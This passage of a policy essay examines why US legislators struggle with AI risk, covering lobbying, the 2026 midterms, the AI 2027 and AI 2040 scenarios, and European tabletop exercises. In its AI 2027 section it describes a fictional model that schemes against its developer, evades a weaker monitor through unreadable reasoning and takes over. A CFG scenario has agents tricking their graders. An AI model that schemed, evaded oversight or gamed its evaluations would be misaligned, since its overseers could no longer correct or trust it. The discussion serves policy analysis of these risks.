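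A shortage of expertise may already have weakened the 2022 export controls on chips sold to China. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, had heard that the controls limited the chips' computing power but overlooked their memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data), which was higher than in the best chips. He asked whether this was a fatal flaw. Clark did not say whether it was, but he said the Department of Commerce needed more technical staff to design such controls and monitor compliance. Tokuda pointed out that the administration had proposed cutting up to a fifth of the workforce at the agency that houses CAISI.

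Expert staff alone would not be enough, because they cannot assess a model they have never heard of. Transformer's June 2026 newsletter issue *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic had released its Mythos model internally about a month before the US government knew of it. President Trump had just signed an order giving the government early access to some models, but companies take part voluntarily.

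### Acting on what people can see

Politicians can respond quickly to AI when voters care. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, after opposition to data centres had grown, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new ones, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. He probably had not learned much about AI in between, but his old position had become unpopular with voters.

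Preventing catastrophic accidents has no comparable constituency. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by a government watchdog, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Members can introduce a bill with little effort, but passing one takes time and favours, which they prefer to use on things that voters ask about. As of June, Transformer could find no federal win on the safety of the most advanced models. Low salience seems a plausible part of the reason, but Denise's case illustrates that low salience is different from ignorance.

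Visible harms do get attention. At the hearing, Krishnamoorthi showed a conversation in which a therapy chatbot encouraged a teenager who spoke of getting rid of his parents. The Illinois legislature had just passed a bill to ban such chatbots, and he urged Congress to follow. Moulton noted that Congress was only now beginning to recognize the dangers of social media, 20 years after its invention.

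Rules like these can be good policy, since the harms are real and often better evidenced than loss of control. But they do not address loss of control. Even a moratorium on new data centres does not restrict what companies run in existing ones. Legislators can also overreact to a visible harm. Beall argued that lax early treatment of nuclear energy had led to an accident and then to rules so strict that the country lost the technology. He and Clark both expected something similar if a serious AI accident happened before Congress passed any federal rules.

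### The case that knowledge is not the problem

Even if every member of Congress understood loss of control as well as Beall does, an AI bill would still need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, while an opponent would have to block it at only one of those points. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report on the November 2026 elections, explains why this favours whoever wants no law. AI companies also know what a rule would cost them and can pay people to oppose it full-time, whereas the benefit of avoiding a disaster is spread thinly over everyone. On this view, teaching legislators about AI would do little to get a law passed.

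In June 2026, for example, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and require the leading developers to hire licensed outside auditors. The auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was adequate against catastrophic risks. Shakeel Hashim, who covered the bill for Transformer, called it the most serious AI safety bill yet.

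House Democrats signalled strong opposition to the draft because, Hashim wrote, they were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign for AI safety, opposed it. The analyst Anton Leicht thought it was worth accepting because it would start building the federal expertise that regulation needs. Leicht and the two groups understand AI risk far better than most legislators do. They disagreed about whether getting a federal law now was worth giving up the states' power to pass stricter ones, and more knowledge of AI would not have settled that.

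The same conflict had come up at the 2025 hearing, when Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether a patchwork of state rules would slow America down. Beall thought thousands of state bills would, but he also cited polls showing the public wanted federal guardrails. Clark preferred a federal framework and wanted to keep the option of state laws until one existed.

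### Lobbying and campaign money

POGO calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. The true figure may be lower. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists the amounts in the companies' own filings, which total $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. It attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Older technology companies spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million in the same quarter. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million.

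These totals do not show what the companies asked for, and POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight. Two networks of super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates) fought over AI in 2026, and the one that wanted stricter rules spent more. That spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

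| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light federal regulation | stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

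The figures come from NDTV Profit. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal campaign records done shortly before the election, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

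The networks' most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's law on advanced AI models, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost despite the larger spending on his side, so money alone cannot explain the result. Other legislators may still have learned that writing an AI law can attract a multimillion-dollar campaign against them.

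The victory also cost the winners a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested. Donations also did not reliably buy support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. People who think interests are the main obstacle to better policy can fairly reply that an industry trying to prevent a law does not need many loyal allies, only enough doubtful senators to keep a bill below 60 votes.

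### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races. Polls differ on how many people voted on AI. In an NBC exit poll reported by Nazzaro and Frazin, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest share of any issue on his list, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

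Wording probably explains much of the gap, as it does in the polls on extinction. Buchanan's 1% appears to come from a list of competing issues, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on local electricity prices might not think they were voting on AI. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the NBC question as covering AI and data centres together, which makes the 56% even harder to interpret.

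Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry won only one vote, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some of the measures were bans and others were only advisory. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills's panel that voters were not angry about any one thing that AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

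*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency companies, counted together, had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The cryptocurrency industry provided much of this money, so the results are only a rough guide to the influence of AI companies' spending.

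Republicans had also argued that America must beat China in AI, much as the House committee had in 2025. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said this argument "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). It therefore seems to have influenced Congress more than voters.

The midterms are evidence against the simplest version of the interests argument, in which companies buy whatever policy they like. When voters cared about something they could see, politicians sided with them despite the companies' spending. The midterms are weaker evidence about outside audits of AI models, because few voters have heard of them and companies can oppose them without much publicity.

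### Does AI fit the deficit model?

Long before ChatGPT, social scientists disputed the idea that people reject expert advice because they lack information. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached their hills. Government scientists first said the contamination would pass within weeks. They had relied on research on clay soils, which lock up radioactive caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the Cumbrian hills, plants kept absorbing the caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. Restrictions on selling sheep lasted for years. The scientists ignored a good deal of what the farmers knew about their land and animals, and the farmers came to distrust official assurances. Wynne concluded that people judge the institution giving them information as well as the information itself, often for good reasons.

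In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, the psychologist and legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested the deficit model, which attributes doubt to ignorance, on climate change. People who knew more science and were better with numbers were slightly less worried on average, though the model predicts they would be more worried, and they were also more divided. Those with more scientific knowledge saw greater danger if they held egalitarian values and less if they valued hierarchy and individualism. Kahan argues that people use their skills to defend what their group believes, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends.

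AI does not yet fit Kahan's pattern well. That pattern depends on groups having taken sides, and Americans on the left and the right are about equally likely to expect AI to destroy humanity. An explanation of loss of control may therefore meet less resistance than one of climate change. The left and the right could divide over AI now that Democrats have won an election by campaigning against technology companies, although Republicans such as Abbott and Donalds also moved towards restrictions.

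Wynne's criticism applies to AI more directly. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so further explanation from those companies may persuade few of them. People who live near a planned data centre may also know things about their water supply that the developer does not. But the comparison with the farmers is limited, because they had spent their lives with sheep and nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an advanced AI system.

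The deficit model also fits the American public badly, because on most questions the public is already more worried than the experts. The model fits legislators better, because they can make specific mistakes that information would prevent. Krishnamoorthi told the hearing that AI "should not be released until we know it is safe". A legislator who thinks that rule is sufficient has overlooked that companies use their models internally before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a company's own test. A law that applies only at release would not cover internal use or testing, however worried the legislator who wrote it was.

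### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her problem was not knowing what was in the bill, which a course on machine learning would not have fixed. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

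Legislators who understand the risk and still vote against regulation would be evidence against the view that poor understanding leads to poor policy. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, is close to a test case. He wrote a bill that combines serious audits with preemption of state laws, which many safety advocates reject. His knowledge may have improved the audits, but it did not persuade him to oppose preemption.

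Single cases cannot show whether poor understanding leads to poor policy. A researcher could ask members of Congress to explain what loss of control means and what the blackmail test did and did not show, and then compare their answers with their votes. If knowledge predicted votes among members of the same party with similar districts and donors, the case for better briefings would be stronger. Even then, members who already cared about AI might have both learned more about it and voted differently. A better test would be to brief a randomly chosen half of the offices before the others, and then compare the bills that members in each group sponsored.

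The new Congress will provide a cruder test in January 2027. Many of the same people will return with much the same understanding of AI, but Democrats will control both chambers. If the House passes the outside audits that Democrats resisted in June, the obstacle was probably party strategy. If it passes rules on chatbots and data centres but not the audits, members may still be legislating for the harms they can see, or the companies may have lobbied successfully against the audits. The bills that reach the floor will be more informative than those that become law, because President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

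## What do written scenarios such as AI 2027 achieve?

At the June 2025 hearing, several members of Congress could repeat the warnings about AI but did not work out what would follow if an American company lost control of its own system. A scenario writer has to work this out, because the story depends on what each company and government does next. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues do this for OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

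### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to write internal reports at OpenAI about how a race to human-level AI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In a shorter scenario from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted $100 million training runs, American export controls on AI chips, and models that reason step by step in writing.

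He then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, to produce a sequel. Eli Lifland, his main collaborator, ranks first on a long-running forecasting leaderboard at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research and founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts as a volunteer, and the team credits him with the fun parts of the story.

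The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, and more than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical AI work. Separate research papers support the main forecasts, such as when AI will outperform human programmers, how fast progress will be after that, and what goals the systems might acquire.

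In the podcast episode *50* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland described the central trade-off. A vague account of the future is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely. The date was a similar compromise. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing, but by publication 2027 was only the team's most likely year, and their medians were later. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event is 65% likely to come later. Six weeks after publication, Kokotajlo told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he was by then guessing 2028 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat, 2025).

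### What the story commits its authors to

Each step of the plot depends on a claim about the real world that a reader can dispute.

| Date in the story | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | A model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster | AI that writes code well also speeds up research |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace, and OpenBrain keeps it for internal use | A company gains more from using its best model than from selling it |
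| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | A technology company's security cannot stop a determined state |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | The trend in AI programming continues and new training methods work |
| June 2027 | Progress on algorithms is ten times faster, and most of the human researchers have little to add | AI can learn to judge which experiments are worth running |
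| August 2027 | The White House considers an arms control treaty but prefers to extend its lead over China | Fear of a rival outweighs fear of the technology |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher and is willing to scheme against OpenBrain | Training produces goals that nobody intended and nobody can check |
| December 2027 | OpenBrain has superintelligence | No shortage of chips or ideas stops the acceleration first |

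In AI 2027, "ten times faster" describes only progress in algorithms. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which grows at its usual rate. Overall progress in June 2027 is therefore about 5.5 times faster than normal (half of 10 plus half of 1). To date each later milestone, AI 2027 first estimates how long humans would need to reach it without AI, and then how much AI would shorten the work. A step that would take people four years takes under five months if AI makes the research ten times faster.

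AI 2027 also explains how Agent-4 becomes disloyal. OpenBrain trains its models mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and partly to be honest, but it can reward honesty only where it can check the answer. Elsewhere, a model scores just as well by seeming honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint, much as a chief executive might treat regulation. OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to supervise Agent-4, but Agent-3 can no longer follow Agent-4's reasoning, which has stopped being readable English. AI 2027 says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in faithful English, its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

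In October 2027 a leak makes the problem public, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings, depending on the committee's choice. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the government's trust and eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the superintelligence. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome too.

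AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. It also says that the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly happen five times more slowly, taking about five years. These warnings are easy to forget while reading a story that assigns events to specific months. Readers who judge the whole sequence of events more probable than any one event in it commit the conjunction fallacy.

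### The Vice President reads it

AI 2027 reached Vice President JD Vance, and few other pieces of writing about AI risk have reached anyone as senior. In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Three months later, in an interview in Rome released as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), he said that he was worried about AI and had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest, a reference to Kokotajlo and AI 2027.

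Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and pointed to the arms race with China. If America paused and China did not, he feared, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

One reading is that AI 2027 backfired. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely. Gyges argues that the spies, stolen models and threats to Taiwan make the story a thriller about competition with China, and that only readers who already care about AI safety will notice that it is about safety. Gyges adds that in the story only American AI can turn out well, which makes American victory and human survival look like the same goal.

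But Vance did not dismiss a pause. He had mocked "hand-wringing" in February, yet in May he treated losing control of AI as possible and stopping as something a government might consider. Washington also wanted to beat China long before *AI 2027* was published, so he can hardly have got that aim from the scenario.

Both readings are partly right. The remarks suggest that the scenario, or the conversation around it, drew Vance's attention to loss of control, but they give no sign that it changed how he thought about China. *AI 2027* contains a possible reply to his question. In the story's August 2027, China has an interest in an arms control treaty because it is behind, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The scenario covers this in one sentence but gives the Chinese theft of Agent-2 several paragraphs and a technical explanation of how the thieves split up the files, so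 a busy reader would probably remember the theft.

There is no good evidence that AI 2027 changed American policy. Platformer credits a new frontier model with making officials reconsider AI safety. Vance sounded warier of AI in September 2026, when he spoke of "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). However, he was talking about people treating AI as a person and about certain uses of it, which have little to do with the scenario's plot.

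The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI 2027 did influence Washington, and for the worse. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he calls such stories "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who believe that human-level AI is imminent will give those companies huge sums. The scenario could attract investors even though the leading company's product may exterminate humanity, because they could believe the first half, in which that company becomes enormously valuable, and ignore the endings.

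### How the forecast has fared

Ten months after publishing AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed its accuracy in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number in the story, they compared the pace of actual progress through the end of 2025 with the pace they had predicted. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | Outcome |
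|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% at the start |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months | The leading American companies are within about two months of each other |
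| AI speeds up the leading company's software research | Well behind schedule |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly as the authors expected. To stop these from dominating, the authors grouped the predictions by subject, which gave the lower figure of 65%. They also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track, though they admitted that some had been easy. An independent marker might have been stricter about others.

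At 65% of the pace, everything in the story takes about one and a half times as long. The final acceleration would start 32 months after publication instead of 21, moving from January to December 2027. Superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the authors expected the acceleration to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their personal estimates were later still. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

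Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that human-level AI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's February estimates do not support this very well, since he gave full automation of programming an even chance by 2029 and expected superintelligence about a year later. By then the team had added a note to the website explaining that its median estimates at publication had been somewhat later than 2027. It had also published a separate post on misunderstandings about its dates, some of which were predictable given the title.

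The research speed-up matters more than the other misses because the whole plot depends on AI accelerating AI research. AI 2027 assumed that AI tools were already helping in early 2025. In a later randomised trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI. AI Futures Project has since said that its starting estimate, made without that study, was too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. By contrast, the median answer in a survey of Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding output, but people judge their own productivity poorly, as METR's trial also found.

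Because the gap between companies is narrow, events could also unfold differently from AI 2027. In the scenario's slowdown ending, OpenBrain can stop and rebuild partly because its competitors are some way behind. A company with a two-week lead would find that much harder.

### The argument about the timelines model

The grades so far mostly cover the period that AI 2027 forecast by extending trends. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best programmers in March 2027, and the forecasting model behind that date is more contentious. It starts from METR's measurements of "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the length of the programming tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that.

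In June 2025 a physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main targets was a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

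Such a curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Reaching the goal might take 15 doublings, or about 32 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, it would need ten more doublings, but these would add only about five months. With a constant doubling time, they would add 40 months. titotal objected that the early date therefore came largely from the curve's shape, that the authors had given little evidence for that shape, and that the curve fitted past measurements poorly. titotal also found that a graph the authors had circulated did not match their model.

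The authors defended an accelerating curve, arguing that longer tasks do not keep requiring new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year project. They also think the curve has to bend upwards at some point, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would effectively have an infinite time horizon. They accepted other criticisms, and in July 2025 they announced changes that made the model's median a year and a half later. In December they replaced the faulty graph with a trajectory that the model had actually produced.

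The correction changes the grading substantially. AI's time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the faulty graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that reaches the milestone in March 2027. This does not settle the argument with titotal, because an accelerating curve and a steady one look much alike in the first few doublings.

It is fair to count these errors against AI 2027, but titotal could find them only because the team had published its assumptions and given specific numbers. An essay predicting that AI would "transform society within years" could not have gone wrong in the same way.

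### Scenario scrutiny

A scenario can also be useful to people who do not believe its dates. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every company and government in the story is acting in its own interests. This is a minimum requirement, so a proposal that fails it is in trouble, but passing does not guarantee that the policy would work.

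Representative Krishnamoorthi's rule is that AI should not be released until people know it is safe. *AI 2027* shows how this rule could be followed and still do nothing to prevent a disaster. In the scenario, nobody breaks it for the first six months of 2027, but China steals Agent-2 before OpenBrain has released it, and OpenBrain uses the model to build Agent-3, which it also keeps to itself. The British government has an agreement to see new models before "deployment", but this covers only deployment outside the company, so the government doesn't know about Agent-3.

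Representative Moran's statement that "we have to win this race" is no better, because it leaves out what America would do after taking the lead. The AI Futures Project quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern asking what America would do with a year's lead. America could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Each choice leads to a different scenario, and a politician who has not thought about them does not yet have a plan.

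The paper tests two respectable proposals in the same way. Retraining displaced workers helped in earlier waves of automation, but it fails if AI can also learn the jobs they are retraining for. Making developers legally liable for harm might prevent some reckless products, but a company that fears losing to China next month and suspects that its own AI is misaligned will probably not base its decision on the risk of a lawsuit. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can reasonably reply that liability works well in their scenario. The two sides would then at least be arguing about the right question, namely which future is more likely.

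Writing scenarios changed the authors' own plans. While drafting their next scenario, they wanted America and China to agree to a pause before AI overtook human programmers. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and such a programme became one of their real policy priorities.

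Scenario scrutiny has drawbacks, most of which the team acknowledges. A writer cannot put "with 38% probability, the government nationalises the company" in the middle of a story, so readers cannot tell the confident parts from the guesses. Officials have less time for a story than for a list of recommendations. Writers may also become attached to the one future they have worked out in detail. A reader commenting on the post added that governments do not always follow their interests. An insult on television might change American policy more than any calculation of national interest, and a scenario full of rational leaders would leave this out.

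### AI 2040

AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*. *AI 2040* calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it for ten years.

The two countries agree on a slowdown that each can verify. Several companies in several countries then develop AI gradually and in the open, instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios for *First look* that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the files that contain a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, writes that the plan is meant to avoid both loss of human control and a small group's monopoly over superintelligence. These outcomes correspond closely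 to the two endings of *AI 2027*, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors evidently did not consider even their own "hopeful" ending good enough.

Even in the slow version, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An abstract call for a slowdown could have left this figure out, and a voter worried about jobs might like the plan much less after hearing it.

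*AI 2040* is also a better answer to Vance than *AI 2027* was. He wanted to know what would happen if America paused and China did not, and the plan is for neither to pause unless it can see the other doing so. This depends on the technical assumption that building superintelligence takes a giant data centre, which inspectors can find. If someone discovered how to build it with a few thousand chips, there would be little for them to find. The scenario's own test also applies here, because both countries would have reasons to cheat, and the plan needs cheating to remain slow, visible or pointless for a decade.

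The political steps are harder to believe than the technical ones. The plan needs decisive action from a government that had not managed to pass a law on auditing AI companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Alexander, who helped introduce the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a wish list and a positive vision. It is reasonable to write one, but the strictest version of scenario scrutiny would also require an explanation of how the government would come to act.

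### Five futures instead of one

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios, each with two endings, instead of choosing a single future. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research becomes automated and progress is fast or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or many compete.

CFG began with 25 factors that might affect important decisions about AI, and narrowed them to nine that were reasonably independent. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including America, China and the EU, have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted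 the rest into about ten groups, and consulted outside experts.

In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. By late 2026 progress has stalled and talk of an AI arms race has faded. In one ending, investors lose a great deal of money, but cheap, modest AI spreads widely and benefits people. In the other, a late breakthrough reaches a freely downloadable model, hackers remove its safeguards, and small companies and town councils suffer a wave of attacks. In another scenario, "Big AI", a few companies sell very capable agents and may become too powerful for governments to challenge.

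An official can test a policy against all of these scenarios. Better cyber defences for councils and small businesses would be valuable in the bad ending of "Plateau" and do little harm in the others. A ten-year slowdown like the one in *AI 2040* would waste a great deal of diplomacy if progress stalled by itself. Someone who had read only *AI 2027* might never consider that it could stall.

The scenarios are a selective sample of possible futures, however. CFG left out worlds in which powerful free models circulate without large-scale misuse because misuse is more relevant to policy, though it says explicitly that such worlds are not unlikely. It also left out an arms race between America and China without automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. That judgment seems too confident, because governments have often spent heavily on a weapon for fear that a rival might get it first.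 CFG also attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so a minister who dislikes regulation can prepare for the good ending of "Plateau" and claim expert support for doing so.

Events have so far gone against CFG's "Plateau" scenario. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and in November Republicans were still campaigning on the need to beat China. But CFG had offered the scenario only as a possibility, so it had nothing to retract, whereas Kokotajlo's team had to publish a score of 65%.

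## What happens in a tabletop exercise on AI, and what do officials learn?

In a tabletop exercise, officials sit on a committee like the fictional one in *AI 2027* that decides what to do about the disloyal Agent-4, and they usually have to choose within a few hours. Several governments have tried something similar. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day-long workshop on AI security scenarios for about 30 people, including intelligence officials, according to *AI National Security Scenarios* by the Canadian think tank CIGI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation held two weeks later alongside a symposium in Washington.

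### A cabinet meets FlowGPT

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of three exercises that RAND Europe ran with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In each exercise, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members during a cyber crisis.

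The format comes from RAND's "Day After" method. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that the method was used to study nuclear proliferation before it was applied to information warfare. Players deal with a crisis in two turns. In RAND's American exercises, an expert briefs them at the start of each turn and takes questions. A facilitator then asks what they want to achieve, what they could do and what might result, while notetakers record the discussion.

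In the European scenario, the cabinet faces large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that is among the most advanced. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

The players had to agree on whether this was a national crisis. One hospital that loses its records to blackmailers is a matter for the police and the hospital's technicians, while fifty in a week might justify emergency powers. Nobody had set a threshold in advance, so the players spent time arguing about what they were facing that they could have spent responding to it.

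They also had to decide how to treat the developer. Acting against it would mean admitting that the government had failed to oversee a project it had paid for, and would damage a company the country regarded as a strategic asset. A player in the role of economics minister would have had a reason to call the attacks manageable, whatever the technical advice. Independent advice was scarce because the government had no reliable way to evaluate FlowGPT and depended on what the developer volunteered about its risks. Members of Congress relied on a developer in much the same way in June 2025, when they asked Anthropic whether they should worry about Anthropic's own test.

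The cabinet could influence FlowGPT's owner, for instance by threatening to withdraw funding or pressing the company to block suspicious users. In the second turn, a competing model appeared that was just as capable and had few safety constraints. It was open-weight, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so no company could cut off a criminal who already had a copy. Shutting down FlowGPT would now hurt the national champion without stopping the attacks. The players had to think harder about defence, and their proposals included simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points before criminals did.

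By the end, participants wanted governments to agree in advance on what would make an AI incident a national crisis, and to acquire their own technical capacity to evaluate models. They also wanted reviews of how exposed important systems were to AI-enabled attacks, because a cabinet could not otherwise tell which systems to protect first. They thought governments could use public funding and procurement to press developers for more information. They found it more useful to give the people most at risk specific, practical advice than to issue a broad public warning or say nothing. International negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun, so participants wanted arrangements that could start quickly. They debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

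Little of this would surprise a specialist, and the Federation of American Scientists had already given governments some of the same advice in writing. But the officials in these sessions reached similar conclusions after trying to manage without such preparations, which may make them more inclined to act.

### RAND's American exercises

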